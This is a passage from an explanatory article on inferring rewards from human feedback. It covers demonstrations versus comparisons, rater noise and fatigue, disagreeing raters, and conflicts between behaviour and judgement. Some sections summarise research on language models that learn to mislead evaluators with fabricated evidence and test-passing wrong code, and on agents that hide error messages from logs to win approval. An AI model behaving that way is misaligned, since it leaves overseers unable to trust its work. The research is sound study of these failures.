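| Over the rug | 0 | 1 |
| Round the rug | 1 | 0.5 |
| Through the hall | 0.5 | 0 |

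The owner steers the robot round the rug. The controls are awkward, so demonstrations have a scale of 1. A tidy owner would choose this route with probability e¹/(e⁰ + e¹ + e^0.5) = 0.51, and a quick owner with probability 0.31. A tidy owner is therefore 1.65 times as likely to choose it, which raises the probability that the owner is tidy from 50 to 62 per cent.

Next she watches two videos, one of the robot going over the rug and one of it going round, and prefers the second. Comparisons are easier, so their scale is 2. A tidy owner would give this answer with probability 0.88, and a quick owner with probability 0.27. The comparison alone would therefore favour "tidy" by 3.28 to 1, a probability of 77 per cent. Multiplying the two ratios gives 5.4 to 1, so after both pieces of feedback the robot's probability that she is tidy is 84 per cent.

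The comparison has made the estimate more precise, but enough demonstrations alone would eventually have distinguished a tidy owner from a quick one, because the two differ in how often they demonstrate each route.

### When a second source identifies something new

Comparisons can tell us more than this about the woman who decides each September whether to study. Her choices could not show whether a year of study was a pleasure worth 9 to her, a chore worth −9, or neither.

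We could then ask her to compare a year of study with a year off, judging each year only by what it is like to live through. The usual formula for comparisons counts only the reward within each option, not what follows. At a scale of 1, the probability that she picks the year of study is more than 99.9 per cent if it is a pleasure, 50 per cent if she is indifferent and less than 0.1 per cent if it is a chore. A few answers would therefore show how she feels about studying, which even unlimited records of her choices could not.

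This works only if she can ignore the future. If she thinks about the qualification as she answers, she picks the year of study 61 per cent of the time under all three accounts, as she does in real life. An analyst who wrongly assumed she was judging the year alone would then conclude that she mildly enjoys studying.

The options a person chooses between often matter more than the kind of feedback. In an example by Jeon and colleagues, a comparison between two routes that both reach the goal gives no information about whether reaching it is good. A demonstration gives that information because the person could have stopped short of the goal. A comparison between a route that reaches the goal and one that doesn't would also provide it.

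Jeon and colleagues also simulated a learner that could choose which kind of feedback to request. Demonstrations were the best choice early, when the learner had little information, and comparisons were better later for refining the estimate. In these small artificial worlds, the learner could request a comparison of any two routes, so mixing the two kinds of feedback mainly reduced the number of questions needed.

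The result supported a practice some engineers were already using. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and co-authors trained a reward model for Atari games on demonstrations and then refined it with comparisons. Erdem Bıyık and co-authors used the same order in 2020 to teach robots. A fixed order is sensible if demonstrations always give the learner more information than comparisons at the start, but whether they do depends on how well people demonstrate the task.

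### The cost of trusting people too much

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out that engineers have usually set the scale to 1 or another fixed value, often the same for every kind of feedback. The researchers tested what happens when that value is wrong.

The rug example shows the danger of assuming too high a scale. Suppose the robot assumes that demonstrations have a scale of 5 when the true scale is 1. One trip round the rug then favours "tidy" by 12 to 1, and the robot becomes 92 per cent sure of it. But a "quick" owner struggling with the controls goes round the rug 31 per cent of the time, and each time the robot becomes 92 per cent sure of the wrong reward. If it assumes a scale of 0.2 instead, the same trip moves it from 50 to about 52 per cent, so it learns slowly but doesn't become confident by mistake.

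Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations where a learner had to work out which colours of square a person wanted to cross on a grid. Overestimating people's reliability did much more damage than underestimating it, so the researchers recommend erring on the low side without a good estimate.

To estimate the scale, researchers told people what reward to pursue and then recorded how well they pursued it. An analyst who knows the weights can infer the scale from people's choices. This is hard to do outside a laboratory because people must act on somebody else's values with as much care as they act on their own. When the reward is unknown, the analyst can still use the data to identify the ratio of the scales for two kinds of feedback, as with trips and survey answers.

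Fitting the scale also helped with some errors that are not random. It made the learner more accurate when simulated people thought too little about the future or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but it made no difference when they were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where fitting the scale helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias. For some biases, many different rewards explained the behaviour about equally well, and no value of the scale could separate them.

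The simulations also undermine the rule of starting with demonstrations. When people were reliable, the learner got the most information from demonstrations, because each one is a choice from many routes. When people were very unreliable, it got more from comparisons, even with the same scale for both. A careless demonstrator can end up on any route, including many that give no information about what she wants. A comparison limits her to two routes, and the learner can pick two whose ranking depends on which candidate reward is correct.

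In a small study, seven people then gave five demonstrations for each of five rewards, using slippery controls, and answered five comparisons for each. Fitting the scales separately improved what the learner inferred from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because it could avoid demonstrations made with the slippery controls. The researchers deliberately made demonstrations harder than comparisons, so the study shows that fitting the scale can help, but not how much it would help in ordinary use.

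As in their simulations, the second kind of feedback made it possible to learn more from a small number of questions, but everything it revealed could in principle have been learned from the first kind alone.

### Sources that contradict each other

Multiplying probabilities is correct if the model of each source is correct. If one of the models is wrong, the product can assign high probability to a wrong conclusion.

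Suppose a robot considers three reward functions, in which its owner cares about the rug a lot, a little or not at all. Her demonstrations cross the rug, but when she compares paths, she prefers those that go round it.

| | Cares a lot | Cares a little | Doesn't care |
|---|---|---|---|
| From demonstrations alone | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| From comparisons alone | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Multiplied together | 15% | 69% | 15% |
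| Averaged | 40.5% | 19% | 40.5% |

If both models are right, she probably cares a little, and her feedback was by chance unusual in both directions. But the controls may have made it hard to turn, in which case her demonstrations are not evidence of how she feels about the rug. Or she may have answered as she thought a tidy person would. If one of the sources is worthless and the robot cannot tell which, it should average the two rows. It then still treats both extremes as likely, so it has a reason to ask her another question or choose a route that is tolerable either way.

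When both sources are sound and broadly agree, averaging loses the precision gained by combining them. The learner therefore has to check whether a disagreement is too large to be due to chance, which is what the pooling test checks for trips and surveys.

### Two choices or a paragraph

People can also tell a machine what they want in their own words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares such instructions with choices. In the study, 267 American subjects chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, and then made 13 new, similar choices. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, different information about each subject and counted how many of the new choices it predicted correctly.

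| Information about the person | New choices predicted |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided they were harder ones or came from a set designed to reveal the Allais paradox and similar departures from standard theory. In the easy questions, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average payout, so most people's answers revealed little about their particular tastes.

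The gap of three percentage points between choices and instructions is statistically significant but small, at less than half a question out of 13. However, Claude achieved 65 per cent with no personal information, so the instructions added six points and the choices nine. A conventional model with one measure of risk aversion and logit noise, fitted to the same 13 choices, predicted 75 per cent, which was not significantly different from Claude's 74 per cent.

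Ellis and Huang conclude that the main problem was putting preferences into words. The instructions Claude wrote did better than people's own, and were also more than six times as long on average. When GPT-5.4 did the whole task, the instructions it wrote were no better than people's, but it predicted as well as Claude had when it was given Claude's instructions.

Ellis and Huang call the choices revealed preferences and the instructions stated ones, but the experiment doesn't measure hypothetical bias, because both affected what the agent chose and the agent's choices could determine a subject's bonus. The experiment compares two ways of communicating preferences. The test suited choices because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. For a decision about a mortgage, an instruction like "never risk more than I can afford to lose" might be a better guide than thirteen lottery choices.

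Results also differed widely between people. Choices worked better for 46 per cent of subjects and instructions for 28 per cent, with the rest tied, although 13 questions are too few to classify any one person reliably. The advantage of choices was greater for people who showed more Allais-type patterns. Subjects could pick which source their agent would use, and among those for whom the source made a difference, 56 per cent picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance.

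Some agents received both sources. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the written instructions 67 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 49 per cent. With joint estimation, the data would have determined how much weight each source received. Nobody had estimated the weights these agents used, and a user who switched from one model to the other would have changed them without knowing it.

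### Without the logit curve

All the reward models so far assume that the logit curve correctly turns a difference in reward into a probability. If it doesn't, the estimated rewards can be wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose one rater in five clicks at random and the others follow the logit. One pair of answers differs in reward by 1 and another by 4. Raters choose the better answer 68 per cent of the time in the first pair and 89 per cent in the second. An analyst who assumes everyone follows the logit will estimate differences of 0.78 and 2.05. The ranking is right, but the second estimated difference is 2.6 times the first instead of four times. Rescaling the rewards can't correct this ratio, and a language model trained on them will favour the much better answer less than it should.

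Kallus borrows a remedy from econometrics and estimates the shape of the curve together with the rewards instead of assuming it. For each candidate version of the language model, one of his methods calculates the implied score differences and finds the rising curve that best fits the raters' choices. It then keeps the version with the best fit. Another method uses only the ranking of the comparisons and never estimates the curve. He tests the methods on artificial data and the language model Qwen3, and presents the results as a proof of concept.

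Even a flexible curve cannot fit the data with just any set of rewards, because differences in reward must add up. If answer A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then A must beat C by 2. With the random clickers, raters prefer A to B and B to C 68 per cent of the time each, and A to C 80 per cent of the time. A logit fitted to the first two figures would predict 83 per cent for the third. With enough sets of three answers, such discrepancies determine the true curve. This would not work if each question had only two answers, because each would then give only one difference.

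Even then, the rewards are known only up to a constant for each question and one overall scale. This is enough for Kallus's purpose because the developer separately decides how far the language model may move from its starting point, which fixes the scale.

The method still makes strong assumptions. The same curve has to apply to every question and every pair of answers. If raters are noisier about medicine than about jokes, a large difference between two medical answers will look small, because scale is confounded with taste. Each rater's valuation has to be a common average plus noise unrelated to the question or the answers, so the method doesn't account for two groups of raters who want different things. The comparisons must also cover the answers the model might give, and some version of the model must be capable of the best behaviour.

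Finally, Kallus's method assumes, as the logit does, that raters are more likely to choose an answer when its reward is higher. If they regularly prefer the worse of two answers, the method will learn that the worse one is better.

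## When are comparisons from raters reliable?

An agreement rate is weak evidence of reliability until the analyst knows why the raters agree or disagree. Raters may agree almost perfectly and still regularly prefer the worse of two answers, and those who disagree may all be answering carefully.

Suppose 70 out of 100 raters choose answer A over answer B. Each rater may be unsure and pick A seven times out of ten, or 70 may always prefer A and 30 always prefer B. Two raters chosen at random would agree about 58 per cent of the time in either case (0.7² + 0.3²), so we can't tell from one round of answers whether each rater is inconsistent or the raters have lasting disagreements. High agreement doesn't show that raters are correct either. If B were correct but A sounded so convincing that every rater picked it nine times out of ten, they would agree 82 per cent of the time.

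| Situation | Same rater agrees with herself | Two raters agree | Raters pick the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: each rater picks A 70% of the time, and A is right | 58% | 58% | 70% |
| Lasting differences: 70 always pick A, 30 always pick B | 100% | 58% | No single right answer |
| Shared error: each rater picks A 90% of the time, but B is right | 82% | 82% | 10% |

The analyst needs different data for each column. Asking a rater the same question twice measures her noise, if she has forgotten her first answer. If her two answers match 82 per cent of the time on questions of similar difficulty, she gives her usual answer about 90 per cent of the time. Giving each question to several raters then shows how much they differ beyond that noise. To detect a shared error, the analyst needs some questions whose answers she knows from another source, such as questions about programs she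 can run.

Extra raters help only with noise. If three raters are each right 75 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

If raters are each right 75 per cent of the time and make errors independently, the majority of five raters is right 90 per cent of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 97 per cent of the time. But suppose one question in four has a misleading wrong answer that every rater chooses, and raters get the rest right. Each rater is still right 75 per cent of the time, and so is the majority, however many raters there are.

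### Rankings and fatigue

Transport researchers were measuring noise in people's answers long before such answers were used to train language models. In *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, Bradley and Daly (1994) treated different parts of one survey as separate data sets and gave each its own scale parameter. A falling scale would mean noisier answers.

The ranking data came from about 300 bus commuters in Stockholm. In three separate exercises, each commuter placed nine cards describing possible bus services along a metre stick, from best to worst. An analyst can treat each ranking as eight choices: the top card over the other eight, the next over the remaining seven, and so on. By the eighth choice, the scale had fallen to between 19 and 24 per cent of its value for the first. If one option were better by enough to win 73 per cent of two-way choices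 at the first scale, it would win only about 55 per cent at the last. People seem to think about which options they like best and then place the rest with little thought.

Ignoring this decline distorted the trade-offs. With one scale for all eight choices, commuters appeared to value a journey without a change of bus about as much as a 20 per cent cut in travel time, but with separate scales they valued it 2.3 times as much. Fitting entirely separate weights at each rank improved the fit significantly again, so differences in scale did not explain everything. Bradley and Daly report that Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi also found different weights at different ranks in their 1991 study of the reliability of rankings, and that Hausman and Ruud found more noise at lower ranks in 1987.

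To study fatigue, Bradley and Daly used answers from 243 Dutch travellers who compared pairs of train services on a computer. Each traveller answered 10 to 16 questions. The first had an obvious answer, and the rest came in random order. The table sets the scale for questions 2 and 3 to 1. Its last column shows how often an option would be chosen in later questions if its lead over the other option were large enough to get it chosen 73 per cent of the time at that scale.

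| Question | Scale | Chance of picking the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 1.00 | 73% |
| 4–5 | 0.76 | 68% |
| 6–7 | 0.71 | 67% |
| 8–9 | 0.66 | 66% |
| 10–11 | 0.57 | 64% |
| 12–13 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 14 and later | 0.36 | 59% |

The sharp fall after question 11 may partly reflect a change in who was answering, since some travellers had finished by then. The fall disappeared when Bradley and Daly replaced the real answers with simulated ones that had constant noise, so the statistical method did not cause it.

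Fatigue did much less harm than ranking. The estimated value of an hour was 11.60 guilders without the separate scales and 11.24 with them, and the trade-offs showed no sign of changing as people tired. Randomizing the order helps because it keeps any one kind of comparison from always coming at the end. Bradley and Daly recommend stopping at about ten comparisons and using only the first three or four places of a ranking. These limits come from two surveys about public transport, and someone comparing two essays may tire sooner.

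Comparisons may also be less noisy than ratings. Bradley and Daly describe an experiment by Swait and Louviere in which people either chose between two options or said whether a single option was acceptable. Both tasks gave the same relative weights, but the comparisons were somewhat more precise.

### What raters think the question is

Liu and colleagues say that the feedback language model developers collect is noisy, subjective and different from one rater to another. Some of that variation comes from the instructions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 study by Buyl and co-authors in which raters had to apply principles such as helpfulness and honesty. The raters had wide discretion over what the principles meant, and often reached different judgements. Asking a rater the same question twice would not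 reveal this variation, because she can apply her own reading of "helpful" consistently for months.

Raters may also answer differently when they know what their answers are for. Treiman and co-authors, cited by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, found that people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have. Their answers then show what they want the machine to do. That may be what the developer needs, but it is poor evidence of what the raters would choose for themselves.

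### Raters persuaded by wrong answers

Many raters approve of answers with certain features, whether or not the answers are correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites separate studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long, assertive or flattering to their opinions. It also cites work by Singhal and co-authors, who used a reward model fitted to votes from a question-and-answer website to train a language model. The language model's answers became longer and worse.

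Wen and colleagues then tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes a language model better at its task or only better at convincing people. In one task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers could check the model's work on both tasks, because groups of three to five people had worked out the right answers about the passages without a time limit, and each program was run against an average of 34 tests.

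The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and the programmers ten. Correct judgements earned more money, so a lack of stakes, which distorts hypothetical surveys, is not an obvious explanation for the results. Each person judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and never saw the same question twice.

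The trained models scored highly with three different rewards. For the passages, one reward model imitated people's judgements of similar arguments and another came from public votes on chatbot answers. For programs, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| | Passages, judgements of arguments | Passages, public votes | Programs |
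|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, but approval rose because people accepted more wrong answers. In the first column, their judgments became less accurate than chance. They did not put in less effort, since readers used their full three minutes before and after the models were trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

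Suppose evaluators' mistakes are independent and every wrong answer is equally persuasive. Adding evaluators to a majority vote then makes errors more likely if each evaluator approves wrong answers more than half the time. Before training, one evaluator in the first column approves a wrong answer 41 per cent of the time, and a majority of three does so 37 per cent of the time. After training, the rates are 65 per cent for one evaluator and 72 per cent for a majority of three.

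In the programming task, evaluators' mistakes were correlated. The correlation between an evaluator's verdict and the truth was 0.49. If the truth were all that two evaluators' verdicts had in common, the correlation between them would be about 0.49² = 0.24, but it was 0.63. A likely reason for the extra agreement is the evaluators' habit of writing a few simple tests. The trained model produced wrong programs that passed every test an evaluator wrote. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on the tests. In the passage task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

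The passage results may partly reflect the time limit, since most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters, and the programming reward was designed to copy people's weak checks. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. Accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the reward was the cause.

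### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can also misjudge an AI's behavior because she didn't see the relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software while a person sees only the log of messages the computer prints. Similarly, someone may give a chatbot a thumbs-up without seeing the web pages it read.

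In their model, the rater works out what probably happened and chooses between the logs according to the two-option logit, using her expected reward for each log instead of the actual reward.

The standard method assumes that the rater knows the actual rewards. It therefore learns how good the agent's work looks to her, and trains the agent to make its work look better.

In an invented example of how this goes wrong, an installation works half the time. Working software is worth 6 to the owner, a failure she knows about −4, a failure the agent hides −6, and not attempting the installation 0. The average reward is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1 if the agent leaves error messages in the log, and 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0 if it suppresses them.

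But when the log shows nothing, the owner thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent has hidden a failure, and assumes that otherwise it didn't try. She therefore values silence at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2, which is better than −4 for an error message. Suppressing errors then looks worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = 2.4, so the agent learns to do it. She would have to put the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds before leaving errors visible looked better. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent gains approval by making the rater overestimate its work.

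Suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose another package installs successfully nine times out of ten, and the log is empty unless something goes wrong. The agent can instead print a long log that proves the installation worked. The owner finds the long log tiresome, so success with it is worth 5 instead of 6. A visible failure is worth −4 in either case.

| What the agent does | True average | How it looks if silence suggests a 50% chance of success | How it looks if silence suggests an 80% chance of success |
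|---|---|---|---|
| Installs quietly | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Installs with a long log | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

A doubtful owner gets long logs she doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent gives up something of value to avoid being underestimated. A trusting owner gets an agent that does nothing, since an empty log looks like a success. The quiet installation she wants never looks best because, unlike doing nothing, it might produce an error message.

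Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, at least one of these failures must occur when the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best. Even unlimited comparisons do not help, and neither do extra raters who see the same log and interpret it the same way.

The possible repair is for the developer to learn what raters believe when they see each log, much like asking the woman considering a course what she thought her chance of promotion was. The fit can then separate those beliefs from the raters' values. This is enough in the example with long logs, but not in the example with hidden errors. There, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was ready to suppress errors, so the developer can't learn from any comparison how much the owner would mind.

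The researchers tried the repair on a simulated rater in four versions of the examples. The standard method never found the best behaviour, while the repaired method found it in three versions. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the comparisons in that version did not determine the reward. In practice, a developer would also have to find out what real raters believe, which may vary from person to person. A small error in the assumed beliefs is guaranteed to do limited harm only if the comparisons would otherwise determine the total reward.

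### Judging the decision or the result

Raters who see everything may still answer a different question from the one the developer has in mind. When people compare short clips of a robot's behaviour, the usual model assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best the robot could have done. When actions have certain outcomes,

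regret = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the best total reward the robot can still earn from a given position.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows the robot taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With a scale of 1, a model based on regret predicts that 98 per cent of raters will prefer the first clip.

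In another example, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. A second car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The car about to hit the wall has the higher total reward, because the scrape carries a penalty and the speeding has not yet led to one.

Knox and colleagues collected people's comparisons in a simple grid world. Regret predicted the comparisons better than summed reward did, and the reward functions they fitted using regret led to behaviour closer to what people wanted. The regret model has its own demanding assumption, that raters can recognise a good decision. A novice watching two chess openings, for example, probably can't tell which moves are good.

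A developer who assumes that raters compare summed reward will misread the 98 per cent, and will fit a reward that makes each step towards the goal worth 2 more than each step away. This is a shaped version of the true reward, so it may fail when circumstances change, as the three accounts of the woman deciding whether to study did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. The two models agree when chance plays no part and both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task.

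One remedy is to get people to answer more like whichever model the developer has chosen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this. Showing people the regret or summed reward of each clip worked well, but a developer who could calculate those numbers would not need raters. Training people to follow a particular model also worked well in the original task. When people applied their training to a new task, though, those trained on one of the models no longer followed it at all, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

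The choice of preference model matters less when a rater compares two single answers from a language model, because the preference models are largely equivalent in that case. It matters more when she judges an AI agent that works through many steps, since she must decide whether to reward sensible choices or a lucky result. For example, raters who judge results will favour an agent whose reckless change happens to fix a program, but those who judge decisions may not.

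### When raters want different things

None of these remedies applies if raters answer consistently and know the facts but disagree. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that in that case a standard reward model can favour an option that is worse for people on average.

Suppose 70 per cent of raters mildly prefer a new option to the existing one, by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30 per cent strongly oppose it, by 5 units. The average is

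0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5) = −0.8

so the new option is worse on average. Under the logit formula, the mild supporters choose it 73 per cent of the time and the strong opponents less than 1 per cent of the time. Overall, 51 per cent of answers favour it:

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 = 0.514

A model with one score for everybody therefore ranks the new option higher. If the opponents disliked it by 100 units instead of 5, the average would fall to −29.3, but the new option would still win 51 per cent of the answers. The opponents already rejected it almost every time at 5 units, so we couldn't tell from their answers how much more they disliked it.

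The same weakness can affect what a reward model learns about particular features. In an example adapted from Aouad and colleagues, half the raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and jokes a weight of −1, while the other half give accuracy 0 and jokes 1. The average weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for jokes. But the standard fit gives more influence to raters whose answers are less predictable, in this case the ones who care only about jokes. If accuracy and jokes are independent and normally distributed across answers, each of these raters counts almost 1.5 times as much as each of the others. The reward model then gives jokes about 23 per cent of the weight it gives accuracy, although their average weight among raters is 0.

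The standard loss compares predicted probabilities with raters' answers. The sign estimator only counts how often raters chose the higher-scoring answer, and picks the scores that maximize this count. In the example, raters choose the more accurate answer more than half the time, however many jokes either answer contains, so the best scores correctly depend on accuracy alone.

This works if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every person whose tastes differ from the average in one direction, somebody differs by the same amount in the other. The joke example meets this condition, but the 70/30 example does not, because its strong opponents are much further from the average than its mild supporters. The new option wins 51 per cent of the answers in that example, so the sign estimator also picks the option that is worse on average. The estimator corrects a distortion in how the standard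 method combines people's answers, but it cannot recover strong feelings that the comparisons do not record. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that no method can recover average utility from such data for every possible pattern of tastes.

The average also depends on the assumption that everyone's answers are equally noisy. As with the two commuters who had different weights, we can't tell from comparisons whether the 30 per cent care five times as much about the new option as the majority do, or care the same amount and answer more consistently. In the second case, the majority's choice might be better on average.

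Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was a language model given one real person's answers to a long survey. The models gave their probability of preferring each answer in 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The standard fit disagreed with the average preference on about 12 per cent of pairs, and the sign estimator on about 8 per cent. When the researchers made tastes vary much more, these figures rose to about 18 and 11 per cent. The simulated tastes were not exactly symmetric, so the sign estimator seems to tolerate some departure from its main assumption. But language models simulating people may disagree less sharply than people do, or about different things.

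The method also needs a lot of data. Its error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as many comparisons, whereas halving the error of an ordinary estimate takes four times as many. Like Kallus's method, it does not determine the overall scale.

### Conditions for trusting comparisons

Developers can meet some of the conditions below by designing the task better. Whether raters' tastes are symmetric is out of their hands.

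| Condition | Study | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| About ten comparisons per session, in random order | Bradley and Daly | Surveys of train travellers |
| Enough time and information to catch a convincing mistake | Wen and colleagues | 45 evaluators, two tasks with known answers |
| Raters see what the agent did as well as what it reported | Lang and colleagues | Proofs and a simulated rater |
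| Raters judge by the standard the model assumes | Knox and colleagues | People's comparisons in a simple artificial world |
| Tastes are roughly symmetric, if one score must serve everyone | Aouad and colleagues | Proofs and simulated people |

Expert raters help most when they can check things that others can't. A programmer who reads code carefully may find a fault that simple tests miss, but all of Wen and colleagues' programmers had experience, and most still got worse at judging the model's code after it was trained. Giving more time to the raters who supply the training data isn't always enough either. One of the reward models for passages was trained on judgements made without a time limit, yet the language model trained with it misled new evaluators more often. Experts are also no better than other raters at seeing messages that an agent has deleted, and their tastes may be less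 typical of the system's users.

AI assistants can help a rater judge answers, for example by writing harder tests, criticising an answer or arguing the other side. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. An assistant that misses the same errors as the rater would make her more confident without making her more accurate. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to sabotage code, but theirs did little better than chance on their own model.

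Real outcomes are the best check on errors that raters share, because they don't depend on what raters find convincing. A developer can check a random sample of verdicts instead of every comparison. A sample of 200 would estimate an error rate of 45 per cent to within about 7 points, which is enough to show that evaluators are close to guessing. The sample has to come from the current version of the model, since the evaluators in these experiments were more accurate before training than after it. For some questions, such as which of two condolence letters is kinder, no later event shows who was right, so a developer can only measure how consistent raters are and how much they differ.

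## What should be done when behaviour and judgement conflict?

A person can disagree with herself as well as with other people. Suppose a woman watches short videos on her phone most evenings. From what she gives up to watch them, an analyst estimates that an evening of videos is worth 3 to her. Her survey answers, on the same scale, put it at 1, and there are enough data to rule out chance. Her viewing may reflect temptation as well as value, and her answers may reflect how she likes to see herself:

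value + temptation = 3

value + self-image = 1

A value of 1 fits these equations if temptation adds 2 and self-image has no effect. A value of 3 fits equally well if there is no temptation and self-image subtracts 2 because she enjoys the videos but is embarrassed to say so. Two equations can't determine three unknowns, so a pooling test could show that the two sources conflict, but not which is closer to the truth. Averaging the two sources doesn't solve this, because the resulting value of 2 is right only if temptation adds 1 and embarrassment subtracts 1.

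The analyst can narrow the range of values the videos might have by assuming only the direction of each error. If temptation never makes her watch less than she would like, the videos are worth at most 3. If embarrassment never makes her overstate her enjoyment, they are worth at least 1. When the alternative is a dull programme worth 0.5, she is better off with the videos at any value in that range. When the alternative is a walk worth 2, the analyst has to assume which source to trust, and under what conditions. Researchers disagree about which assumption to make.

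### Choices under the right conditions

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) defines welfare in terms of the woman's choices, not what she really wants underneath them, so there is no hidden value to infer. By its definition, she unambiguously chooses one option over another if she never picks the second when the first is available.

Suppose that at breakfast someone would choose a walk that evening over watching videos, but at nine o'clock she chooses the videos. At both times she would choose either one over an evening of adverts. The walk and the videos then both rank above the adverts, but neither ranks above the other because her choice between them changes. Bernheim and Rangel show that rankings made this way never form a cycle, and that no other criterion can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice.

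They call the time of day an ancillary condition, a feature of the situation that affects her choice but that a planner should not count as part of the options. To tell ancillary conditions from features of the options, they suggest imagining that the planner chooses for her. If the planner picks a red car, the car is still red, so colour is a feature of the car. But it is no longer true that she chose it at nine o'clock, so the time belongs to the act of choosing.

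An analyst who wants to rank the walk against the videos has to discard one of her choices. Some people would discard the evening choice, because temptation is strongest when the videos are within reach. Others would discard the breakfast choice, because she can appreciate the pleasure properly only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel accept that choices alone can't settle this, and would keep both, leaving the ranking ambiguous, unless somebody gives a good reason to drop one. If a person's choices conflict often enough, a planner who follows this approach will have very little guidance.

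Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, list five circumstances in which choices are more likely to depart from a person's interests: she chooses passively, the decision is complex, she has little experience of it, somebody is marketing to her, or the costs and benefits fall at different times. For example, an employee who stays in whatever pension plan her employer picked has revealed little about how much she wants to save. Their remedies include making people choose actively, studying the choices of experienced people, and combining many people's choices so that random errors cancel. According to Healthcare Economist's *Revealed Preferences* (2008), they also think that what people say they want should be given some weight.

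For the videos, the list includes reasons both for and against trusting her behaviour. The next video starts automatically, the app is marketing to her, and the tiredness comes the next morning, which are all reasons to distrust it. But she has watched on hundreds of evenings, and that experience is a reason to trust it, unless she has only formed a habit. An analyst can use the list to argue for an anchor, but not to determine how much of the 3 is temptation.

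Another possible standard is her reflective judgement, meaning what she would endorse if she knew the facts and had time to think. This corrects for haste and ignorance but less for self-image, which may affect her most when she is thinking about what kind of person she wants to be.

### What people would choose and what would make them happier

Asking people which option would make them happier might seem to resolve the conflict, since temptation and embarrassment would matter less. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) gave survey respondents pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. In one pair, respondents compared a job paying $80,000 that allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night with a job paying $140,000 that required unusual hours.

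The two answers usually agreed, but their differences were systematic. The effects people expected an option to have on their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped explain their choices, even after the researchers controlled for expected happiness.

Someone who takes the $140,000 job while expecting to be less happy may be making a mistake, or she may want things besides happiness, such as security for her children. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that researchers who treat such choices as mistakes are misreading what people want. Predicted happiness is therefore a third measurement with its own unknown, and adding it to the two equations would give three equations and four unknowns. Both questions in this study were hypothetical, so the reversals show a conflict between two judgements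 rather than between judgement and behaviour.

### Users with inconsistent preferences

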